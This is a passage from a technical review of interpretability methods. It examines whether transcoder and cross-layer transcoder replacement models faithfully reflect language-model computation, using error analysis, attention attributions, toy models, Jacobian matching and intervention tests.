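Interventions expose another problem. Let $\varepsilon(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$ be the error when the input is $x$, and suppose an intervention upstream changes the input by $\delta$. In the original model, the MLP responds to the new input, which amounts to an error of $\varepsilon(x+\delta)$. The local replacement model keeps using $\varepsilon(x)$. Its response therefore differs from the original's by

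$$\varepsilon(x+\delta) - \varepsilon(x)$$

What matters here is how much the error would have changed, and its size on the original prompt doesn't tell us that. Suppose the original MLP writes $2x$ in some direction, one substitute writes $1.5x$ and another writes $2x - 0.5$. On a prompt where $x=1$, both substitutes have an error of 0.5. If an intervention then sets $x$ to 0, we get:

| | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=0$ | Change |
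|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $2x$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| $1.5x$ plus stored error | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| $2x-0.5$ plus stored error | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The two substitutes have identical error nodes on the original prompt, but one predicts the effect of the intervention perfectly and the other misses a quarter of it. Replacement and completeness scores can't distinguish the two, because the scores depend on how much influence comes from error nodes on the original prompt.

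When Ameisen and colleagues compare the two models under perturbation, they add the errors back as constants in the local replacement model and freeze attention in both models. The comparison therefore tests how the transcoders respond to a change, but it can't detect a mistake about attention because attention patterns are fixed in both models. They suspect that the effects diverge much more in size than in direction because the local replacement model lacks normalisation.

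*ADAG* (2026) avoids reconstruction errors by tracing influence through the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoders. It leaves the forward pass (the computation of the output) intact and simplifies only the backward pass that computes the attributions. Its graph has nodes for input tokens, neurons and output logits, and needs no error nodes. But the graph has no nodes for attention, and it omits neurons whose attribution falls below a threshold. The simplified backward pass can also mispredict what happens after a large change.

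### Features that matter because they are silent

Leaving inactive features out of a graph assumes that they play no part in the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found a clear counterexample.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that fire on almost any user request activate this group, so Haiku seems to treat questions as unanswerable by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect.

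When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers had suppressed the group of "can't answer" features, weakening some and turning others off completely. An ordinary graph for "Basketball" leaves out the features that were turned off, even though Haiku might have apologised if they had stayed active.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0 and receives +3 from the general request features and −4 from the features for Michael Jordan. Its preactivation is −1, so it doesn't fire, and its outgoing edges are all zero because each is proportional to its activation. If we remove the −4, the feature fires at 3 and promotes an apology. Its incoming edges are still well defined while it is inactive, so researchers can add it to the graph and see what is suppressing it, provided they know which feature to add.

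Comparing two similar prompts can reveal such features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by comparing a prompt about an unknown name, Batkin, with one about a known name, Jordan. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes led Haiku to answer with words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations.

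The contrast works only if researchers already suspect what the answer depends on. Comparing Michael Jordan with another famous athlete, for example, would not reveal the "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones turn on. But if two features each suppress a third strongly enough on their own, removing only one of them would leave the third inactive.

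### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both of the failed prompts. Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two streams. Sparse autoencoders describe each stream as a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $v$, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the score gives

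$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\;v_m^\top W_{QK}\,v_n + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the sum is a QK attribution, which measures how much a feature on the query token and a feature on the key token together raise or lower the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 such pairs for one head, so researchers sort the attributions and examine the largest.

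Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers and pass through a chain of heads. With 16 heads per layer, a route across five layers has 17 options at each layer (any head, or none), which makes about 1.4 million possible routes, before counting the token positions each could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head. They can then split the edge into contributions from each head, called head loadings.

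One research team tried three ways to account for attention in a replacement model. When they replaced attention with a transcoder-like module, or added sparse autoencoders to the attention outputs, errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at each layer, but with this method, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt.

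On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads seem to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier copied the information "the last token was Aunt" onto "Sally". Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of selected heads, leaving the rest of the model's input unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence about Haiku itself, because the intervention targets the QK computation that the earlier graph left out.

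In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed Haiku's answer. But we still know little about how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from the question.

The method also revealed circuits the team had not expected. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they clash. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku does not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that Haiku first works out the total.

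QK attributions explain attention scores, but the softmax sets each token's weight according to its score relative to the others. A token can get a large weight because its own score is high or because every other score is low, and the method cannot automatically identify the second case. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, splitting a head's query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces. Scores are high when the query and key align within these subspaces.

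### Replacing attention as well

Lorsa goes further and trains a sparse replacement for the whole attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* applied it to two models. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads of each layer, with 128 active on each token. Training minimises the squared error between the original layer's output and Lorsa's, much as for a transcoder.

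Lorsa's many heads help if the original heads each have several functions or share one between them. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads, which someone analysing one head at a time could easily misread. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads respond to the first number. One fires for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits 4 to 6, and the third for last digits 6 to 8, so only 36 activates all three. In automated tests on a smaller model, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, scoring better in 6 comparisons, worse in 3 and the same in 15.

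Lorsa is still weakest at explaining which positions heads attend to. Groups of its heads share QK weights to limit the drop in performance, so it is unclear whether researchers can interpret each head separately. An early search also found no Lorsa heads that work together across layers as induction requires. Lorsa's errors correlate with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so even when both methods agree on a circuit, they may be missing the same parts of it.

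The OpenMOSS team's Complete Replacement Models use both Lorsa and transcoders, and their graphs include separate nodes for attention. For each of these nodes, Neuronpedia lists the query and key features that contribute most to which tokens it attends to. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* with a new version of the Dallas graph for Qwen3-1.7B. Neither Neuronpedia's page nor the announcement gives reconstruction or output-match scores, so readers can't judge from them whether the extra nodes make the graph more accurate.

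Another option is to simplify the model's own attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further to use as few links between tokens as possible while keeping prediction loss near its original level. After this training, OLMo-7B used 0.44 per cent of its attention links, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer heads. But the result is a new model, and similar loss doesn't show that the original used the same circuits. The method makes most sense for a developer willing to deploy the sparse version, because the explanation then concerns the model people use.

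### Does replacing attention make a claim more secure?

Replacing attention lets researchers make a stronger claim, but about a model that may be further from the original. Claims made with frozen attention are conditional on the original model's exact attention pattern. If a substitute computes the pattern, the graph can show why a head attended to a token, but the original head's attention may have had a different cause. The substitute's errors also add to those of the transcoders. The graphs from the two attention replacements that Kamath and colleagues rejected covered more of the computation in principle, but explained less because so much influence came from error nodes.

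QK attributions seem safer for supporting a specific claim about attention because they leave the original heads in place and show the unexplained part of each attention score as a separate term, although the features can still be wrong. Complete replacement may be more useful for exploration, when researchers don't yet know which heads matter.

Researchers can check whether attention needs explaining on a given prompt by running the same intervention in the original model twice, first with attention patterns frozen and then with them free. If suppressing a feature lowers the answer's logit by 1 in the frozen run and by 3 in the free run, changes in the attention patterns account for the other 2. The effect can also be smaller in the free run, because other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to change the "Aunt Sally" answer when they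 froze the patterns of all the other heads.

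## Can a replacement match every activation and still compute differently?

A replacement can match every activation and still compute differently, at least in small networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. In one published example, a transcoder memorises an input that the original network treats like any other. In another, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges two of the original's steps into one. It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their mechanisms beforehand.

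### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a single layer that takes the absolute value of each entry in its input vector. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The first neuron handles positive entries and the second handles negative ones. Olah trained transcoders with a tanh sparsity penalty on random inputs whose entries were each either zero or a number between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly these neurons. In this case, low error and few active features were enough to recover the mechanism.

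Olah then changed the training data but not the layer. One particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, now made up 5 per cent of the examples. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output. It fires on $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls this a "datapoint feature", and nothing in the original layer corresponds to it.

The sparsity penalty explains why the datapoint feature appears. On $p$, the original's method needs three active features, one for each nonzero entry, while the datapoint method needs only one. Using fewer features on $p$ is only worthwhile if $p$ occurs often. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the degree of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

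The datapoint feature matches the original's output on $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, its activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes 1 to each of the first three entries. But if we raise the first entry of the input to 1.1, the original outputs (1.1, 1, 1) and the datapoint feature writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). An attribution graph for $p$ would also wrongly show that the second output depends on the first input.

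Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and cookie notices. Language models very likely memorise some of them, and a datapoint feature for a memorised passage correctly describes the model. But we can't tell from finding such a feature in a transcoder whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

The two versions of the layer differ in how they respond to small changes. The Jacobian is the matrix that records this, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. For the first three entries at $p$, it is

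$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

Here the penalty equals 6 because six entries are off by 1. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector $v$ and compares the results. Averaged over many random vectors, this comparison gives the same penalty up to a constant factor.

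In the toy model, the new penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three entries of $p$ were still slightly misaligned with the neurons they should have copied.

A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep gradient while barely firing, so it can change the Jacobian while barely increasing the sparsity penalty. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar effect "gradient masking". The tanh sparsity penalty discourages this because it comes closer to counting active features.

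A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable in a real model. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include small sensitivities to those other concepts. Olah regards these as side effects of superposition that a transcoder needn't copy. The note is explicitly preliminary and tests Jacobian matching only on this one-layer toy model. Any Jacobian test also covers only small changes around the tested inputs, so a transcoder could pass it and still respond wrongly when researchers switch a feature off completely.

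*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) measured Jacobian agreement in Anthropic's 18-layer model. Agreement got worse as the transcoders got larger, although larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error. One cause is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP may respond to changes in many more. A set of small matrices, only a few of which are active at a time, matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same sparsity.

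### Does matching every layer prevent this?

Olah also gives a reason for optimism. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if their memory contents also match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Transcoders must similarly reproduce the original's state at every layer, using only one nonlinear step each time. A replacement can therefore compute differently from the original only within a step, as in the absolute-value example.

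This argument works better for per-layer transcoders (PLTs) than for CLTs, because a CLT can compute a layer's output from the state at any earlier layer. In the sorting analogy, a CLT could read the unsorted list once and compute every later memory state directly from it. Its states would match at every step even though no step depended on the one before.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

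Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network in which exactly this happens. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The network has four inputs, each of which is +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know the mechanism. The first layer has four neurons:

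$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

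The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

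A PLT trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but kept the two steps. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when both XORs were true.

No reconstruction or output-matching score can tell these two replacements apart, since both are perfect on every input the network can receive. An interchange intervention can. The paper does not include the following swap, but we can work out the result from the weights. Take (1, 1, 1, −1) as the base, for which only the second XOR is true, and (1, −1, 1, −1) as the source, for which both are. We run the network on the base and replace $e$ and $f$ with their values from the source:

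| | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CLT after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The original's output turns on because its second layer reads the new value of $e$. In the CLT, the first-layer features have already written the final answer from the unchanged inputs $a = b = 1$, so the output stays off if the second-layer features remain inactive. An unused feature could happen to fire, though, because the swap creates a state that was absent from the CLT's training, with $a$ equal to $b$ but $e$ equal to 1. The PLT passes the test because its second layer receives the same four values as on the source.

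### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

When the researchers posted an early version online, one commenter asked them to find inputs, such as numbers other than +1 and −1, on which the CLT gives the wrong output. The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Another questioned whether the skipped step matters if a one-layer CLT can do the task.

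Lange agreed that unfamiliar inputs would be a useful test, but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input even though their circuits differed.

In the XOR network, the commenter's test would also detect the CLT's shortcut. The second neuron acts on values that the first layer has already transformed nonlinearly, so the boundary where the output turns on has corners. Each first-layer feature can only add a change along a straight boundary that extends forever, so no finite number of them can match the original network on all real-valued inputs.

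In the general case, causal abstraction implies Lange's standard. The weaker standard may be enough for forecasting behaviour, but not for monitoring or editing an intermediate step, which requires knowing that the model performs that step.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards shortcuts

A CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the length of each active feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Take a feature with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, and set the constant $c$ in the penalty to 1. If the feature writes to one layer, it costs $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. There are then two ways to produce the next layer's output:

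- The same feature can write to that layer too. The joined vector now has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the total cost rises to $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$.
- A second feature can fire in the next layer. The total cost rises to $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$.

The extra output adds 0.13 to the penalty in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Training therefore favors a CLT that computes as much as it can in early features, as long as reconstruction doesn't get worse. A PLT can't reduce its penalty this way.

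A CLT can only use lookup tables up to a certain size. If the network combined ten XORs instead of two, it would need 21 neurons, while a table like the CLT's would need 1,024 features just for the inputs on which the answer is true. The penalty applies only to active features, so a longer table doesn't increase it, but it does use more of the CLT's limited number of features. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible in larger networks and that a CLT might then have to learn the intermediate steps. However, CLTs with tens of millions of features can still store many special cases.

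They suggest penalising the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one, but they had not tried this. A commenter who had experimented with something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but a CLT could still skip steps within that range.

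### Do CLTs skip steps in real language models?

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible case of this when they introduced their method. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces that path to features in layer 1.

This is mostly an advantage. If each Copenhagen feature only strengthens the last, one feature gives the same information as seven, and a single missing feature is less likely to stop researchers from tracing the path. But in the PLT graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

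It is hard to tell whether two layers repeat the same computation or the first computes an intermediate step for the second. In the XOR network, the values $e$ to $h$ have different directions from $i$, so the first layer can't be computing an early version of the second layer's output. Lange and colleagues also recommend cutting the connection between two layers. The behaviour should survive if both layers only strengthen the same feature, and break if the later layer depends on what the earlier one computed, as happens in their network.

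They looked for signs of skipped steps in two language models. In GPT-2 small, they trained CLTs and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers also trained their layers jointly. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much each layer's features contributed to the top prediction on several dozen prompts. With PLTs, all layers contributed about equally, but with a CLT, the first two layers contributed almost everything.

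These results are what we would expect if CLTs skip steps, but they don't show that CLTs do. A CLT that correctly merges repeated features would also have more activity in early layers. The contribution scores are even weaker evidence, because they count everything a CLT feature writes, including to later layers, toward the layer where it reads. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two sources.

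### The MIT licence

The PLT and the CLT also suggest different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts a specific word in the MIT licence, a short software licence found in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, a group of late features that promotes forms of "sell", such as "selling" and "sale", combines with another group that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Some connections from words specific to the licence could represent memorisation. Lange and colleagues interpret the graph as general language circuits with a small memorised correction.

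The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or fire on everything. It has no counterpart to the features for lists of verbs. Someone with only this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorised the text.

The researchers tested whether the verb features are specific to the licence. The features fired on 11 of 20 other prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the opposite direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. So the CLT seems to lack a general feature that affects Gemma's output.

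This doesn't settle which account is right. The verb features sit in late layers and directly promote present-tense verbs, so suppressing them would probably change the tense however Gemma arrived at the word. The experiment supports the last step of the PLT's account but doesn't test whether Gemma gets there by recognising a list of verbs. Lange and colleagues admit that the CLT could be correct here and that the PLT may have invented the intermediate steps. They also say elsewhere that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, for reasons they can't yet explain. If so, the licence may be an unusually bad case for CLTs.

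A swap like the one for the XOR network would be more informative. Researchers could copy the activations for the verb list from a prompt with "-ing" verbs into the licence prompt partway through the model, then check whether the late verb features and the prediction change.

### Do transcoder features correspond to anything in the original?

Shabalin and Piotrowski used Jacobians to examine which parts of a transcoder resemble the MLP it replaces. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so they could split it into the part from "neuron features", which each line up with a single neuron, and the part from all other features. They then measured the cosine similarity between each part and the MLP's Jacobian.

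In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Other layers were similar. The remaining features are the main reason to train a transcoder instead of using neurons, but on this measure they hardly reflect how the MLP responds to its input.

That judgment may be too harsh on transcoders. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so a feature that copies one neuron can match it more easily than one that summarises a group. If Olah is right about superposition, part of the Jacobian isn't worth matching. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe a case in which transcoders seem to help. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings fire, and transcoder features that each combine two to four neurons correspond more cleanly to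 "red". But Shabalin and Piotrowski tested agreement only for small changes, and they say they don't know whether the original model represents such features.

They also found preliminary evidence from two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with a correlation between these two measures of −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. This fits the idea that CLTs depart from the original model in their cross-layer connections. However, a feature that correctly summarises work done by neurons in several layers might also look unlike any one of them.

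### Do the same features come back?

If a feature exists in the original model, we might expect to find it again when we train a second transcoder from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Only 30 per cent of the features recurred for a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

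Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the second run. The results depended heavily on the type of transcoder:

| Transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 |
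| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 |

A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of its strongest features on each token. In the smaller of the two TopK transcoders, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features. Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only roughly doubled the number of recurring features. Many of the features that weren't neuron features also stayed close to their random starting directions, which suggests that training did not shape them much.

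The JumpReLU result doesn't fit the paper's summary, which says that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. At least 54,000 of the 67,000 recurring features, or about 80 per cent, were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features but don't explain them. This gap matters because the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues use for circuit tracing also rely on JumpReLU.

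Even features that don't recur across training runs may reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features in sparse autoencoders have little effect individually but lie in small subspaces that do recur. For example, if a model represents something in a plane, two training runs may divide the plane along different axes. An explanation that refers to the plane could then apply to both runs, even if one that refers to a single axis doesn't.

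Getting the same result from different random starts doesn't prove that a replacement is faithful either. Olah's datapoint feature results from repeated data and the sparsity penalty, and the CLT's shortcut results largely from the penalty. Both would probably reappear with a new random start, because neither the data nor the penalty depends on it.

### A test against known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model that gives transcoders a definite target to recover. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token. This makes the neurons much easier to interpret. In an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

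The researchers then trained a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP. It also had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so it could have copied the MLP exactly. Its normalised error was only 0.01. But when they matched each neuron with the transcoder feature whose output direction was closest, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated random vectors would score roughly 0.24. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's output did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Transcoders also did better than sparse autoencoders in every variation the researchers tried.

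So predicting an MLP's output from its input seems to recover more of the mechanism than reconstructing the output alone. An error of 1 per cent was still compatible with learning many output directions only roughly. But the average treats all neurons equally, so the transcoder may have learned the common neurons well and missed rare ones that hardly affect the error.

Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result with an MLP from a real language model, Gemma 3 4B. They trained a new MLP with the same design and number of neurons to imitate it. The copy explained 97.7 per cent of the variance, but 27 per cent of the original neurons had no close match in it. A copy with an eighth as many neurons still explained about 85 per cent of the variance, but fewer than 1 per cent of the original neurons had a match.

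A smaller copy can't give every neuron its own counterpart, so it has to mix some of them together. To study this mixing, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse one. The copy had an error of 0.078, and each of its neurons drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the copy combined original neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. Anyone who used this copy to explain the sparse MLP would describe its outputs fairly accurately but misdescribe its neurons.

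The Sparse Transformer is probably an easy test for transcoders, because its MLPs are already sparse in the way transcoders assume. In most language models, many MLP neurons are active at once, and there is no agreed list of units to recover. For those models, researchers have to rely on interventions to check whether a replacement responds as the original does.

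## What do intervention tests show about replacement models?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the effects matched their graphs' predictions. The predictions were fairly accurate over a few layers and much less accurate over many. Some of the agreement would have appeared even with useless features.

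### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

With a per-layer transcoder (PLT), researchers can change what a feature writes and let the rest of the model respond. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so changing all of its outputs as the model runs can count one effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 along some direction at layer 2 and another 1 at layer 3, and the original model's layer 3 writes that amount only in response to layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 already makes layer 3 write 1 less, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 lowers the total by 3 instead of 2.

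Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature, a new activation for it and a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, add to the stored MLP output the change in activation times the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
4. Run the model again with the stored attention patterns, holding the MLP outputs in the range at their new values. Later MLPs respond as usual.

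The MLPs inside the range can't respond to the intervention, so no effect is counted twice, but this also blocks real effects that would pass through them. In the graph for the "DAG" acronym, most of the effect of the "Analytics" features passes through features in layer 13 and later, so a range that included those layers would hide it.

The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range from the altered stream, then returns the resulting state to the original model at the end of the range. This captures indirect effects that pass through other features. However, the replacement model computes those effects, so the method partly tests the replacement against itself. Errors also build up with each round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking graphs.

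The case studies typically multiplied the activations of a group of features by −1. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. For 36 + 59, suppressing Haiku's features for a final digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect from adding 6 to 6.

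### How well do graphs predict the effects of ablation?

Case studies cover only a few hand-picked features, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each ablation changed the model's output. A feature's total influence on the output in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

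They then measured effects between features. For a source feature that reads at layer $i$, they patched layers $i$ to $i+2$ and recorded the change in every later feature, as a fraction of that feature's original activation. They compared these changes with the influence in the graph, which counts paths of every length. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings.

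The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others most. But the test uses ranks and absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph is right about the size of an effect, or even about whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the image generator FLUX, using graphs for 86 target features from its case studies. The researchers ablated the 30 most influential features in each graph, one at a time, in the original FLUX rather than the local replacement model, because the graph describes the replacement model and would agree with it by definition. The mean Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Two pairs of features with similar influence in the graph could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

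### Perturbing both models side by side

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. At one token, they added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random direction, or changed an upstream feature. They consider the upstream change the closest to what happens on ordinary text. They calculated how each model's activations changed at every later layer, then compared the two models' changes.

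One layer after the intervention, the differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest CLT, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8. The match got worse with every further layer, as the direction of the effect drifted gradually and its size could become very inaccurate.

Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they did slightly worse on the direction of intervention effects and clearly worse on their size. This is good evidence that measuring reconstruction error can't replace an intervention test. PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' squared error was lower one layer after the intervention but grew somewhat faster over later layers.

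### Why direct effects prove little

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → "Austin". If we suppress feature A in the original model, B will almost certainly weaken, but we would learn very little about the model from this.

The reason is that B's preactivation is just the dot product of the stream with B's encoder vector. Constrained patching changes the stream by a known amount along A's decoder vectors. With attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, and no MLP free to respond in between, the change in B is

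$$\Delta h_B = \Delta a_A \, w_{A \to B}$$

where $w_{A \to B}$ is the weight that the graph used for the edge in the first place. If A has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, setting A to zero lowers B's preactivation by exactly 1. The same would be true if both vectors were random numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that steering experiments are almost certain to confirm direct interactions, and guaranteed to do so when the patching range ends at the layer where the target reads. The real test is whether C and "Austin" also respond, which depends on whether the original model's MLPs write less of C when they receive less of B.

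The correlation of 0.72 combines direct and knock-on effects. When patching covers layers $i$ to $i+2$, features that read at layer $i+3$ or earlier can show only direct effects. The graphs probably predict knock-on effects less well than the combined correlation suggests, but we can't tell how well from that figure alone.

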